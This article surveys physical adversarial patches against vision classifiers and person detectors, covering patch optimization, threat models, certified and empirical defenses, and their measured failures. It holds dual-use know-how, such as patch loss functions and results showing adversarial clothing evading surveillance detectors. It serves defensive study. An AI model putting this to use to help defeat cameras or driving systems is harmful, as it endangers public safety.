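# Defenses against physical adversarial patches and their track record

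## What an adversarial patch does and where a defense can act

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make a vision model give a wrong answer. Outside the laboratory it is usually a printed pattern, such as a sticker on a road sign or a sheet of cardboard held in front of the body. The attacker only has to place the pattern in the camera's view, and needs no access to the camera or the image files. Surveillance, face recognition and automated driving depend on models that process camera images. Since 2017 researchers have published many patches against such models, along with defenses meant to keep the models' answers correct.

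Most of this work concerns image classifiers and object detectors. A classifier takes a whole image and returns one label with a probability, while a detector returns a list of boxes, each with its own label and score. Brown, Mané and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration on a classifier in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a widely used classifier, returned "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table and photographed it again, VGG16 returned "toaster" with 99% confidence.

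### Making a patch

Pasting a patch into an image replaces some pixels and leaves the rest alone. In symbols:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image, an array with a number between 0 and 1 for each colour channel of each pixel. The mask m is an array of the same size, with 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The patch's colours are in δ, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The image that reaches the model, x', has the patch's pixels where m is 1 and the original pixels everywhere else. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) used masks of 42×42 pixels on images of 299×299, about 2% of the area. The permitted masks and the attacker's knowledge of the system make up the threat model, the stated limits within which a defense has to hold.

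Finding a good δ resembles training a network in reverse. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit the images. The patch maker freezes the weights and adjusts the pixels of δ by gradient descent, starting from random or blank values. One round runs as follows:

1. Draw an image at random from a training collection, along with a position, rotation, size and brightness for the patch.
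2. Paste the patch in and run the model on the result.
3. Compute a loss, a number that falls as the output approaches the error the attacker wants.
4. Compute the gradient, which gives for each patch pixel the direction of change that would lower the loss fastest, and move every pixel a small step that way.
5. Clip the values back to the range from 0 to 1, so that they remain displayable colours.

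After many rounds the patch works on images outside the collection. Brown and colleagues wrote the goal as

δ̂ = arg max over δ of E[ log P(ŷ | A(δ, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants, A applies the transformation t to the patch and pastes it into image x at location l, and E is the average over random draws of x, l and t.

Averaging over images and positions lets a patch work beyond the ones it was optimized for. When Karmon and colleagues optimized a pattern for one image and one position, shifting it by a single pixel brought the correct label back. Patterns they optimized over 100 images and random positions also worked on new pictures. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the technique of averaging over viewing conditions in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* and named it Expectation Over Transformation. They 3D-printed a turtle with an optimized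 surface and photographed it from many angles. The classifier labeled 82 of 100 photographs "rifle" and only 2 as some kind of turtle. They also found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object's appearance. A patch can accommodate that change because nothing limits how far its pixels depart from the original scene.

That freedom is also the main reason a patch can be printed. The older type of adversarial example changes every pixel by an amount too faint for people to notice, and printers and cameras distort colours by similar amounts. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, measured how much this weakens the attack on six images, changing no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255. The classifier got none of the six digital files right. After the images were printed and photographed, it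 got three right, compared with five when there was no attack. To apply a faint perturbation to the whole view, an attacker would also have to repaint everything the camera films, whereas a patch is only one object in the scene.

Faint perturbations can survive printing. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reported that a significant fraction still worked when photographed with a phone. Xu and colleagues later printed and photographed the image at every optimization step and used the loss from the photograph. With changes of at most 4 levels out of 255, the classifier misclassified all six printouts. The sample is small, and the attacker must be able to run the printer, camera and model together, so a strong, visible pattern is much easier to use.

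### Object detectors and their scores

A detector proposes many candidate boxes, and for each it computes a position, a size and a score for every class of object. Many detectors add an objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains any object. YOLOv2, which appears often in the patch literature, divides the image into cells 32 pixels wide and makes five predictions per cell, so an image of 416×416 pixels yields 845 candidates. Several candidates usually land on the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and discards others that overlap it too much.

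This structure explains why a patch made for a classifier tends to fail on a detector. *DPatch* (2018) points out that Faster R-CNN, another common detector, generates about 20,000 regions for classification, far more than a classifier patch can influence. The attacker has to optimize the patch against the detector's own box and class scores.

*Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) distinguishes hiding attacks, which make the detector miss an object that is there, from appearing attacks, which make it report one that is absent. Other writers, including Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, call these vanishing and fabrication attacks. The 2018 paper reports success rates of up to 92.4% against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, at distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles up to 60 degrees to either side.

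Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a detector's predicted box matches the true box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A prediction usually counts as correct if its IoU with a real object of the same class exceeds 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a picture contains ten people and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Lowering the confidence required for a box to count tends to raise recall and lower precision. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) defines average precision (AP) as the area under the precision-recall curve. AP runs from 0 to 1, and patch papers mostly multiply it by 100. Mean AP usually averages over classes, but some papers average over IoU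 thresholds as well or instead, so comparing figures from different papers requires checking how each defines it.

Both types of attack reduce AP, since hiding lowers recall and appearing lowers precision. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran hiding attacks on eleven undefended detectors. AP for people averaged 30.74 and ranged from 4.56 for Deformable DETR to 65.14 for YOLOv7. They also photographed printed patches, which became less effective with distance, as AP rose from about 60 to 85 when the camera moved back to 9 metres.

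Many papers instead report attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker intended. The rate depends heavily on what counts as success. In tests by Karmon and colleagues on new images, with colours kept in the valid range, the classifier assigned the attacker's target label at least 90% confidence in 28.3% of attempts. It ranked that label first in 74.1% of attempts, and ranked any label other than the original first in 78.9%.

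### The first patches

Brown and colleagues published the toaster sticker in December 2017. *LaVAN* followed a month later with smaller patches that did not overlap the main object, though Karmon and colleagues tested them only on image files. *DPatch* applied the idea to detectors in 2018, again digitally. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) later pointed out that DPatch never clipped colours to the valid range, so its patterns did not correspond to real images. In April 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé出 published the first printed patch that hid a person, in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. The patch targeted YOLOv2 and was a square of about 40 centimetres that a person held in front of the body.

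Their loss function shows what printing adds to the problem:

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image, which the attacker wants to lower. L_nps adds up how far each patch pixel is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. L_tv penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns over noise. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms. With the patch pasted into test photographs, recall fell from 100% to 26.46%, while a patch of random noise lowered it only to 87.14%. Recall on the clean photographs was 100% by construction, because Thys and colleagues used the detector's own output on them as the correct answer. For the printed patch, they provided film footage and judged that it worked quite well, but gave no counts. The patch had to be near the middle of the body, and it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

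Attackers have since removed several of these restrictions. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) tested posters and clothes against a range of detectors. *AdvScene* (2026) describes later clothing attacks that model body pose and the way cloth deforms, as well as adversarial eyeglasses and 3D shapes. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents an attack that needs no access to the detector's internals and adapts the patch's size and position to each image. The attack suppressed detection in 77.5% of cases under the paper's own test protocol, with a median patch area of 8.3%.

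### Why a small region can decide the answer

Most of this work uses convolutional networks, which turn an image into a grid of internal features and then combine them into a label. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives the receptive field in ResNet-50, a common classifier, as 483×483 pixels, larger than the 224×224 images that such networks usually take. A small patch can therefore influence most features, wherever it is in the image.

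Xiang and colleagues measured the effect with patches covering 3% of each ImageNet photograph, taking a separate prediction from each feature. On clean images, 59.9% of these local predictions were already wrong, as expected for features that mostly respond to background. Under attack, 84.4% were wrong, and the final label was wrong for 99.9% of images. The number of corrupted features only partly explains the wrong labels. The patch also produced extremely large values in favour of the wrong class, and a few such values can outweigh many ordinary ones when a network averages its features.

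A patch's reach is somewhat smaller than large nominal receptive fields suggest. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence within a field roughly follows a bell curve, strong at the centre and weak towards the edges. Designers can also build networks with much smaller fields. Xiang and colleagues cite one with 17×17-pixel fields that still classifies about as well as AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. A small patch can affect only a small, countable share of the features in such a network, and several defenses exploit this limit.

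### Where a defense can act

When a camera photographs a stop sign with a patch stuck to it, light from the sign passes through the lens to the sensor, and the camera's processor turns the signal into an array of pixels. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes physical attacks, which interfere before or during image capture, from digital attacks, which alter the pixels afterwards. Once the image is captured, the patch is part of the data, and the defender can intervene.

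A defense that acts on the input can search the image for the patch and blank it out or paint over it. It can also rewrite the image with a generative model so that the patch loses its effect, which is called purification. Neither method requires changing the model that processes the image, which helps anyone who has bought a detector and cannot retrain it. Both can damage harmless content, since a busy poster or a patterned shirt may resemble a patch.

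Once the image is inside the network, a defense can act on the internal features, for instance by capping or removing the abnormally large values that Xiang and colleagues observed. This requires access to the network's layers. A defense can also act on the weights before the system is deployed. The builder can include patched images in the training data so that the model errs less often when a patch appears.

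A defense can also run the model many times on partial views of the same image and take a vote. Each view masks part of the image or, in a method called ablation, all but a small part of it. A small patch can appear in only some of the ablated views, and a suitable set of masks will include at least one that covers the patch completely. The running time grows with the number of views.

Surveys classify defenses differently. Wei and colleagues sort them into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, while Liu and Xu (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Robustness*, separate those that remove the patch, reconstruct the input or change the model. Neither scheme indicates how well a defense works. Zheng and colleagues compared nine defenses and found that performance varied widely, with no systematic link to type.

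### Tested defenses and proved defenses

For someone choosing a defense, the kind of evidence behind it matters more than where it acts. An empirical defense is supported by tests against particular attacks, while a certified defense comes with a mathematical proof, for individual images, that no patch within the threat model can succeed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) draws the same contrast for adversarial examples in general.

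How much a test shows about a defense depends on the attacker it assumes. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and observe the outputs, or practise on a substitute model. Even a white-box attacker may not know the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of the defense and restricted only by the threat model. Many defenses that did well against older patches failed against adaptive attacks. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) broke two early ones, Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking, with white-box attacks that took their pre-processing into account. A defender's own adaptive tests can also mislead. *On Adaptive Attacks to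 Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen published defenses against adversarial examples whose evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* introduced the first certified defense against patches. The defense computes the lowest and highest value that each internal feature could take under any permitted patch, and carries these bounds through to the output. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, the image is certified as robust to those patches.

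A defense can be measured by its clean, robust and certified accuracy. If a defended classifier correctly labels 800 of 1,000 test images with no patch present, its clean accuracy is 80%. If it still labels 550 correctly after an attacker adds patches, its robust accuracy under that attack is 55%. If the defense returns the right label for 400 images and can prove that no patch allowed by the threat model would change it, its certified accuracy is 40%. A stronger attack within the threat model may lower the robust accuracy, but not below 40%, so the true worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 55%.

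That floor holds for certified recovery, which guarantees that the system returns the right label. Certified detection guarantees only that a patch that changes the label will raise an alarm, and the operator then needs some other way to proceed. Both guarantees hold only within the threat model. Zheng and colleagues note that certified defenses depend on strict assumptions about the size and number of patches, so a patch larger than the proof allows is not covered.

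## Deciding which patches the defense must withstand

A defender has to decide which patches the system should withstand before choosing or testing a defense. Most research on certified defenses considers an attacker who places one square patch anywhere in the image, fills it with any colours and knows everything about the defense. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) adopts this threat model and also requires a conservative estimate of the patch's size. It classifies an image many times with different parts masked. Xiang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs with patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels, and *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sizes. Both papers took these sizes from earlier work, which makes results comparable, but neither derives them from an attack that someone might carry out with a printer and a camera.

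### The choices in a threat model

Classifier papers usually state patch size as a share of the image, while papers on person detection scale the patch to the person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets the side of a standard patch to 0.2 times the diagonal of the box around the person, so the patch takes up more pixels as the person comes closer.

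Position matters most for detectors, because a patch can hide an object that it does not touch. *DetectorGuard* (2021) distinguishes patches that lie over the object, close to it and far from it. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), DPatch made detectors miss the objects in an image, even though it measured only 40×40 pixels and could be placed anywhere. A defense that assumes the patch is on the object does not cover this attack.

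The attacker can usually choose any pixels, but a naturalistic patch has to resemble an ordinary picture, which weakens it somewhat. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, undefended detectors kept an AP above 71 for people carrying dog-like patches, compared with 34 to 44 for three types that did not have to look natural. It would still be unsafe to assume that a patch will look natural, since the attacker can drop the restriction at any time. Assuming that a patch will look strange is also unsafe, because naturalistic patches don't.

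Certified defenses allow for an attacker with full knowledge of the system. For an empirical defense, the attacker's assumed knowledge is whatever the test attacks used. Zheng and colleagues analyzed ten defenses and found that the original papers for only five discussed adaptive attacks.

The table shows what each family of defenses assumes. Empirical defenses seldom state a maximum patch size, but they rely on how the patch looks or on what it does inside the network. Certified defenses allow any patch content but need limits on the size and number of patches.

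| Family of defense | Size, shape and number | Look or effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for unusual texture | Usually no stated limit | Abrupt colour changes, or high entropy (disorder among pixel values) |
| Training a network to find patches | Similar to the training patches | Similar to the training patches |
| Using a generative model to find or repair patches | Usually no stated limit | Unlike the content of clean images |
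| Suppressing internal features | Usually no stated limit | Abnormally large values inside the network |
| Training the model on patched images | Similar to the attacks used in training | Similar to the attacks used in training |
| Certifying by limiting what each vote sees | Stated maximum size and number | Any |
| Certifying by masking | Every allowed patch fits under a mask | Any |
| Certifying a detector | Stated size and number, sometimes also position relative to the object | Any, though some guarantees cover only hiding attacks |

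### From percentages to physical sizes

A square patch that covers a fraction q of an n×n image has sides of n·√q pixels. On a 224×224 image, patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% have sides of about 23, 32 and 39 pixels.

A printed patch fills less of the image the farther it is from the camera. Suppose a person 1.7 metres tall holds the 40-centimetre patch that Thys and colleagues printed, and appears 400 pixels tall in a 416×416 image. One metre then spans about 235 pixels, so the patch is about 94 pixels wide and fills 5% of the image. At twice the distance, it is 47 pixels wide and fills 1.3%.

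A certificate for patches of up to 3% does not apply to the closer view. It applies only when the person appears about 306 pixels tall or less. The limit is 250 pixels for a 2% certificate and 177 for a 1% certificate. Printed patches tend to work best at close range, where these certificates don't apply.

The calculation assumes the person holds the print straight. Certificates usually describe the patch region as an upright square, so the relevant size is the smallest upright square that contains the print. Thys and colleagues optimized their patch for rotations of up to 20 degrees. At that tilt, the 94-pixel print needs a square 121 pixels wide, or 8.4% of the image.

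Shrinking the whole image to 224×224 reduces the 94-pixel print to 51 pixels wide but does not change these percentages. Cropping does change them. A traffic-sign classifier usually receives a crop that the sign nearly fills, so a sticker takes up the same share at any distance. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) assume a patch that covers 2.4% of the image. On a sign 60 centimetres wide that fills the crop, that is a sticker about 9 centimetres wide.

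### When the patch is larger or has another shape

For a 32-pixel patch on a 224×224 image, PatchCleanser's default setting uses masks 64 pixels wide that start at most 33 pixels apart, so any 32-pixel patch fits under at least one of them. A 33-pixel patch can be positioned so that every mask leaves a row or column of it uncovered. The classifier may still give the right answer, but PatchCleanser's proof of robustness no longer applies.

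*ObjectSeeker* (2022), a certified defense for detectors, uses the same masks to remove patches that can vary in size and shape. It blanks out everything on one side of a vertical or horizontal line and repeats this for many lines. The detector has to recognise the object from what remains.

Empirical defenses can fail in the same way, even when they state no limit. Zhang and colleagues tested Feature Norm Clipping, which caps large values inside the network, on the detector Faster R-CNN. At the standard patch size, AP for people stayed above 53 even under adaptive attack, compared with 37 for the undefended detector. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide, the adaptive attack removed all of the defense's advantage. They used a 300×300-pixel pattern at every size, so the larger patch covered more area but had no finer detail.

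A certificate for a square patch also covers any smaller or irregular patch that fits inside the square. The certificate holds whichever pixels in the square the attacker changes, including only those under a star-shaped sticker. In a masking defense, for example, a mask that hides the square also hides the star.

A defense covers a patch only if the patch fits inside a shape the defense was built for, whatever the patch's area. A strip of 5×100 pixels covers just under 1% of a 224×224 image, but it does not fit into a 23-pixel square. Xiang and colleagues showed that any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image fits inside at least one of six rectangles, ranging from 5×224 to 224×5 pixels, and they built masks for all six. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against any such rectangle, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square.

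Defenses that learn from examples may also depend on the patch's shape. NAPGuard, a network trained on rectangular patches, marks what it finds with rectangular boxes. Zheng and colleagues report that it does worse on irregular patches, with an average precision (AP) of 78.5 for a square patch, 75.5 for a circle and 74.1 for a dog shape. Shape may not be the cause, because the differences are small, each shape came from a different attack, and one rectangular patch had a much lower AP of 52.2.

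### When there are two patches

Splitting the same area into two patches makes certification harder. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 63.2% against one 2% square and 45.8% against two 1% squares. The defense has to allow for every pair of positions, so certification requires checking combinations of up to four masks instead of two. With 36 masks, this raises the number of distinct masked images from 666 to about 67,000. The extra masks also hide more of the picture.

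Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *MRCert* that two leading certified recovery methods could not certify any 224×224 image against two patches of 48×48 pixels or larger. The methods were PatchCURE, which uses masks, and CrossCert's recovery component, which combines votes from partial views. A 48-pixel square covers 4.6% of the image, slightly less than the 40-centimetre print in the closer view above.

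Even two smaller patches greatly reduce the share of images that can be certified. With one 16-pixel patch, PatchCURE certified 63.5% of ImageNet images. The strictest condition in *MRCert*, which Zhou and colleagues describe as equivalent to PatchCURE's condition for two patches, held for 38.7%. For 32-pixel patches, the figures were 53.4% and 15.6%. A defender who expects two patches in view, whether from one attacker or two, therefore cannot rely on a single-patch certificate.

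Certified detection loses less accuracy, since it only has to raise an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested 5,000 ImageNet images with a total patch area of 1%. Certified accuracy fell by less than 2% when the threat model allowed any rectangle, and by less than 4% when it allowed two squares, though false alerts increased modestly. Empirical defenses for detectors also lost only a little performance when Zheng and colleagues raised the number of patches from one to three.

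### When the pattern covers the clothes

Adversarial clothing breaks several assumptions about patches. The pattern is large, follows the body and has no clear edge because it makes up the garment's whole surface. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) treats such textures as a separate form of attack and describes one that repeats a pattern over a whole T-shirt so that the attack works from every direction.

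Zhang and colleagues printed a shirt and trousers with a texture optimized simultaneously against Faster R-CNN and two defended versions of it. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attempt succeeded if the detector drew no sufficiently confident and accurate box around the person. The success rate was 96% against the undefended detector and between 65% and 98% against nine defended ones. From the front, it exceeded 80% against every defense. Two of the defenses, NAPGuard and Segment and Complete, use networks trained to find patches, and the success rate against them was the same as with no defense.

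The experiment involved only two people and one detector, but it included all the main types of empirical defense. Adversarial training did best. Clothes that Zhang and colleagues had optimized only against the undefended detector failed against the adversarially trained one in about 95% of frames, but the jointly optimized clothes still beat it 65% of the time. That detector had trained on faint changes to the whole image rather than on clothing. *PBCAT* (2025) presents adversarial training meant to cover both patches and textures, and its trained detector found people in adversarial clothes in most video frames.

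### Choosing a size bound

Camera geometry gives a starting point. At distance Z, a camera with a field of view of angle θ sees a width of 2Z·tan(θ/2). A square print of width W that faces the camera therefore fills this share of a square image:

q = (W / (2Z·tan(θ/2)))²

With a 60-degree field of view, the 40-centimetre print fills 5.3% of the image at 1.5 metres, 1.3% at 3 metres and 0.5% at 5 metres. A one-metre poster fills 8.3% at 3 metres. The defender can estimate the maximum patch size from the largest print someone could plausibly carry or attach and the shortest distance at which the system has to work, then add a margin for tilt. If the camera moves, the maximum comes from the frame taken closest to the print. *AdvScene* points out that the camera's path and distance also affect how well a fixed print works, so a test at one distance is not enough. *DetectorGuard* suggests as an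 upper limit that the patch should leave the object recognisable to a human.

A very generous bound on patch size lowers certified accuracy but hardly affects accuracy on clean images. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 62.1% for a 32-pixel patch, 46.1% for 64 pixels and 20.5% for 112 pixels, which is a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy stayed above 80% throughout. Methods that base each vote on a limited part of the image fall to zero certified accuracy at smaller patch sizes. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that PatchGuard certified nothing against a 96-pixel patch.

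A larger bound also requires larger masks or more of them, and each additional mask requires running the classifier again. Under the tiling rule of Lyu and colleagues, covering a 224×224 image with 64-pixel masks takes 49 masks for a 32-pixel patch and 196 for a 48-pixel patch, even if only one mask has to cover each possible patch.

Large masks do the most harm when a small detail decides the label. Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to 32×32 images of German traffic signs, covering a 5×5 patch with 9×9 masks, more than three times the patch's area. A mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of images, but one over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59% because it hid the digits or symbol. With their two normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images, and with the weaker one it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs. Training on masked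 signs raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0%. Before deployment, a defender can run the same check on labelled images for several patch-size bounds to find the size at which the masks begin to hide details the classifier relies on.

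## Finding a patch by its texture, frequency content or saliency

The simplest approach is to search each image for a property that patches have and ordinary scenes lack, such as sharp changes between pixels, disorder among pixel values or an unusually strong influence on the model's output. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) calls such a property a signature and notes that an unknown type of attack may require a new one. The five defenses in this section all use fixed signatures.

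### Searching for the region that decides the label

A saliency map scores each pixel by how strongly it influences the model's output. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, built a defense on such maps, now usually called digital watermarking because it treats the patch like a watermark to be removed. A patch tends to produce a dense cluster of influential pixels, while in ordinary photographs these pixels are more scattered. The defense works as follows:

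1. Classify the image and compute a saliency map for the predicted label.
2. Keep the pixels whose scores exceed a threshold.
3. Shrink and grow the resulting regions slightly to close small holes.
4. Discard connected regions whose area is below a second threshold.
5. Black out the regions that remain and classify the image again.

Hayes tested it on 400 ImageNet photographs with the classifier VGG-19. It corrected 95.9% of successful attacks when a toaster patch covered 2% of the image, 53.8% at 10% and 9.0% at 25%. Weak attacks were harder to find. With 2% patches of the LaVAN type, the defense corrected 98.0% of attacks that had reached 90% confidence in the wrong label, but only 63.0% of those that stopped as soon as the label changed.

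On a clean image, the most influential region is often the object itself, and blacking it out removes the evidence for the right label. Hayes reported that the defense misclassified 12% of clean images. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) reported a larger test, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in which the defense lowered another classifier's clean accuracy from 75.6% to 52.8%.

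Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, added a test of whether the influential region is hostile. A universal patch works in almost any picture, so it should also change the labels of other photographs. SentiNet checks this in five steps:

1. Use Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map of the regions behind a label, and keep the area above 15% of the maximum.
2. Classify segments of the image separately to find two other likely labels, and subtract their heat maps from the first one. This helps separate the patch from real objects.
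3. Paste the remaining region onto clean test images and count how many receive the suspicious label.
4. Fill the same region with random noise, paste it onto the same images and record the model's average confidence.
5. Raise an alarm if the two numbers lie too far outside a curve fitted to clean images.

The noise test is needed because a large cut-out of a dog could change labels just by covering other objects. Noise of the same size would also cover them and lower the model's confidence. A small adversarial patch changes many labels too, but replacing it with noise leaves the model fairly confident.

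Chou and colleagues placed toaster patches covering about a quarter of the picture on 400 ImageNet photographs. The patches fooled the classifier 338 times. SentiNet caught 333 of these attacks and raised false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. In a video test limited to one object and one patch, they filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the frames with the patch and 9.8% of those without it.

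SentiNet may miss a patch optimized for a single picture, because such a patch need not affect other pictures. Chou and colleagues also found that large, partly transparent patches could escape detection and still fool the classifier about 90% of the time.

### Local Gradient Smoothing

Naseer and colleagues looked only at the pixels. Many early patches resemble coloured noise, so neighbouring pixels in them differ sharply. Local Gradient Smoothing measures this difference at each pixel:

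‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

The two derivatives are the changes in pixel value in the horizontal and vertical directions. The defense rescales the gradients so that the weakest in the image becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1, which gives each pixel a score g. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15×15 pixels and sets g to 0 in every block whose average score is 0.1 or less. Finally, it multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, where λ is usually 2.3 and λg is capped at 1. Despite its name, the method darkens pixels rather than blurring them. When λ is 2.3, any pixel that keeps a score above about 0.43 turns black.

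A small example with invented grey values shows the calculation. Suppose part of a patch looks like this, with 0 for black and 1 for white:

```
0.9   0.3   0.6
0.1   0.7   0.4
0.9   0.3   0.8
```

From the top-left pixel, the value changes by −0.6 to the right and by −0.8 downwards, so the gradient is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.0. The same calculation gives gradients of 0.5 for the pixel beside it (value 0.3), 1.0 for the pixel below it (0.1) and 0.5 for the centre pixel (0.7). If gradients in the whole image range from 0 to 1.25, scaling them to between 0 and 1 gives scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. Their average is 0.6, well above the threshold. The defense turns the 0.9 and 0.1 pixels black, and reduces the 0.3 pixel to 0.024 and the 0.7 pixel to 0.056.

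Sunlit leaves could have the same pattern with half the contrast:

```
0.60  0.30  0.45
0.20  0.50  0.35
0.60  0.30  0.55
```

The scores are now 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average of 0.3 is still three times the threshold, so the defense reduces the four pixels to 0.048, 0.162, 0.016 and 0.27. If the image contained no patch and the leaves had its strongest edges, rescaling would raise the scores to 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and all four pixels would turn black. Dense text can trigger the defense in the same way.

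A smooth patch has the opposite effect. If no pixel differs from its neighbours by more than 0.05, the gradient is at most 0.07 and the score at most 0.06, so the defense leaves the patch alone. Such a patch can still go from black to white within 20 pixels. Attackers already have a reason to make patches smooth, and Thys and colleagues penalized abrupt changes when they optimized their printed patch.

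Naseer and colleagues tested Local Gradient Smoothing mainly on noise-like patches. LaVAN patches covering 2% of the image lowered the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 from 75.6% to 11.0%, and the defense raised it to 70.9%. The defense also reduced accuracy on clean images to 71.1%. Adaptive attacks later broke the defense.

Other patches were harder to defend against, even without an adaptive attack. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the defense on person detection with digitally pasted patches. It raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 3.8 to 96.1 against a 100×100-pixel DPatch, but AP changed by between −0.6 and +12.3 points against six natural-looking patches. With the detector YOLOv5s, one printable patch lowered AP to 28.5 without a defense and to 18.2 with it. In an example from the same paper, Local Gradient Smoothing removed edge lines in the scene but left a natural-looking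 patch in place.

### Jedi and the entropy of pixel values

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, replaced pixel-to-pixel change with Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the values in a window are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the window's pixels that have value i. A window of one shade has an entropy of 0 bits, and one divided equally among four shades has 2 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so a smooth patch that passes through many shades can have high entropy even though its neighbouring pixels are similar.

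Tarchoun and colleagues compared patches with random 50×50-pixel crops of ordinary photographs. The patches' average entropy was at least about 30% higher, but the two distributions overlapped. Jedi therefore has to do more than pick out high-entropy windows. It slides a window across the image to make an entropy map and keeps the areas above this threshold:

threshold = μ + (w_tolerance + w_image)·σ

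The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from clean images. The operator sets w_tolerance based on the acceptable risk, and w_image adjusts the threshold to the current picture. Natural edges often pass the threshold too, but they tend to leave scattered fragments, which Jedi deletes. An autoencoder, a small network trained on likely patch shapes, then expands the remaining areas into a complete mask. Jedi paints over the masked region using its surroundings. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a detection-only version that raises an alarm if masking changes the label.

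The evidence on naturalistic patches is mixed. Tarchoun and colleagues argue that patches need high entropy even when they look natural, and they found that forcing a patch to use fewer colours made it much less effective. In three tests with ordinary patches, Jedi located 87% to 93% of them, where a mask counted as correct if its overlap with the patch (IoU) exceeded 0.5. On street photographs with naturalistic patches, it located 38.8%, compared with 73.1% for Local Gradient Smoothing. High entropy may be common in naturalistic patches but not distinctive enough to locate them in a busy street.

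*Saliuitl* (2025) criticizes empirical defenses for relying on a fixed threshold, whether for entropy, semantic consistency or internal activations. Jedi's threshold varies between images, but it still depends on clean data and a setting chosen in advance. Jing and colleagues found Jedi's default settings less effective in their tests and retuned them for some patches. *SpaNN* instead applies many thresholds to the same image.

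### PAD and regions that do not belong

PAD looks for two signs that a region came from somewhere else. Its contents should be unrelated to the surroundings, and its image quality may differ from the rest of the picture. Jing and colleagues combine the signs as follows:

1. Slide a window across the image and compute its mutual information with the windows above, below, left and right. Mutual information measures how much one window's values reveal about the other's. The average becomes the heat value.
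2. Recompress the image as a JPEG at different quality settings and record how much each pixel changes. Regions with different compression histories tend to change by different amounts.
3. Rescale the two heat maps, average them and discard the lowest 80% of values.
4. Remove isolated specks and fill small gaps.
5. Outline every region in the picture with Segment Anything, a general segmentation model. Black out each region that has more than half its area on the heat map.

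Segment Anything supplies precise outlines without prior information about a patch's appearance, so PAD requires no training on patches. Jing and colleagues measured how often each defense's masks covered at least half of a patch. For the six natural-looking patches, the rate ranged from 31% to 81% for PAD and from 27% to 36% for Jedi.

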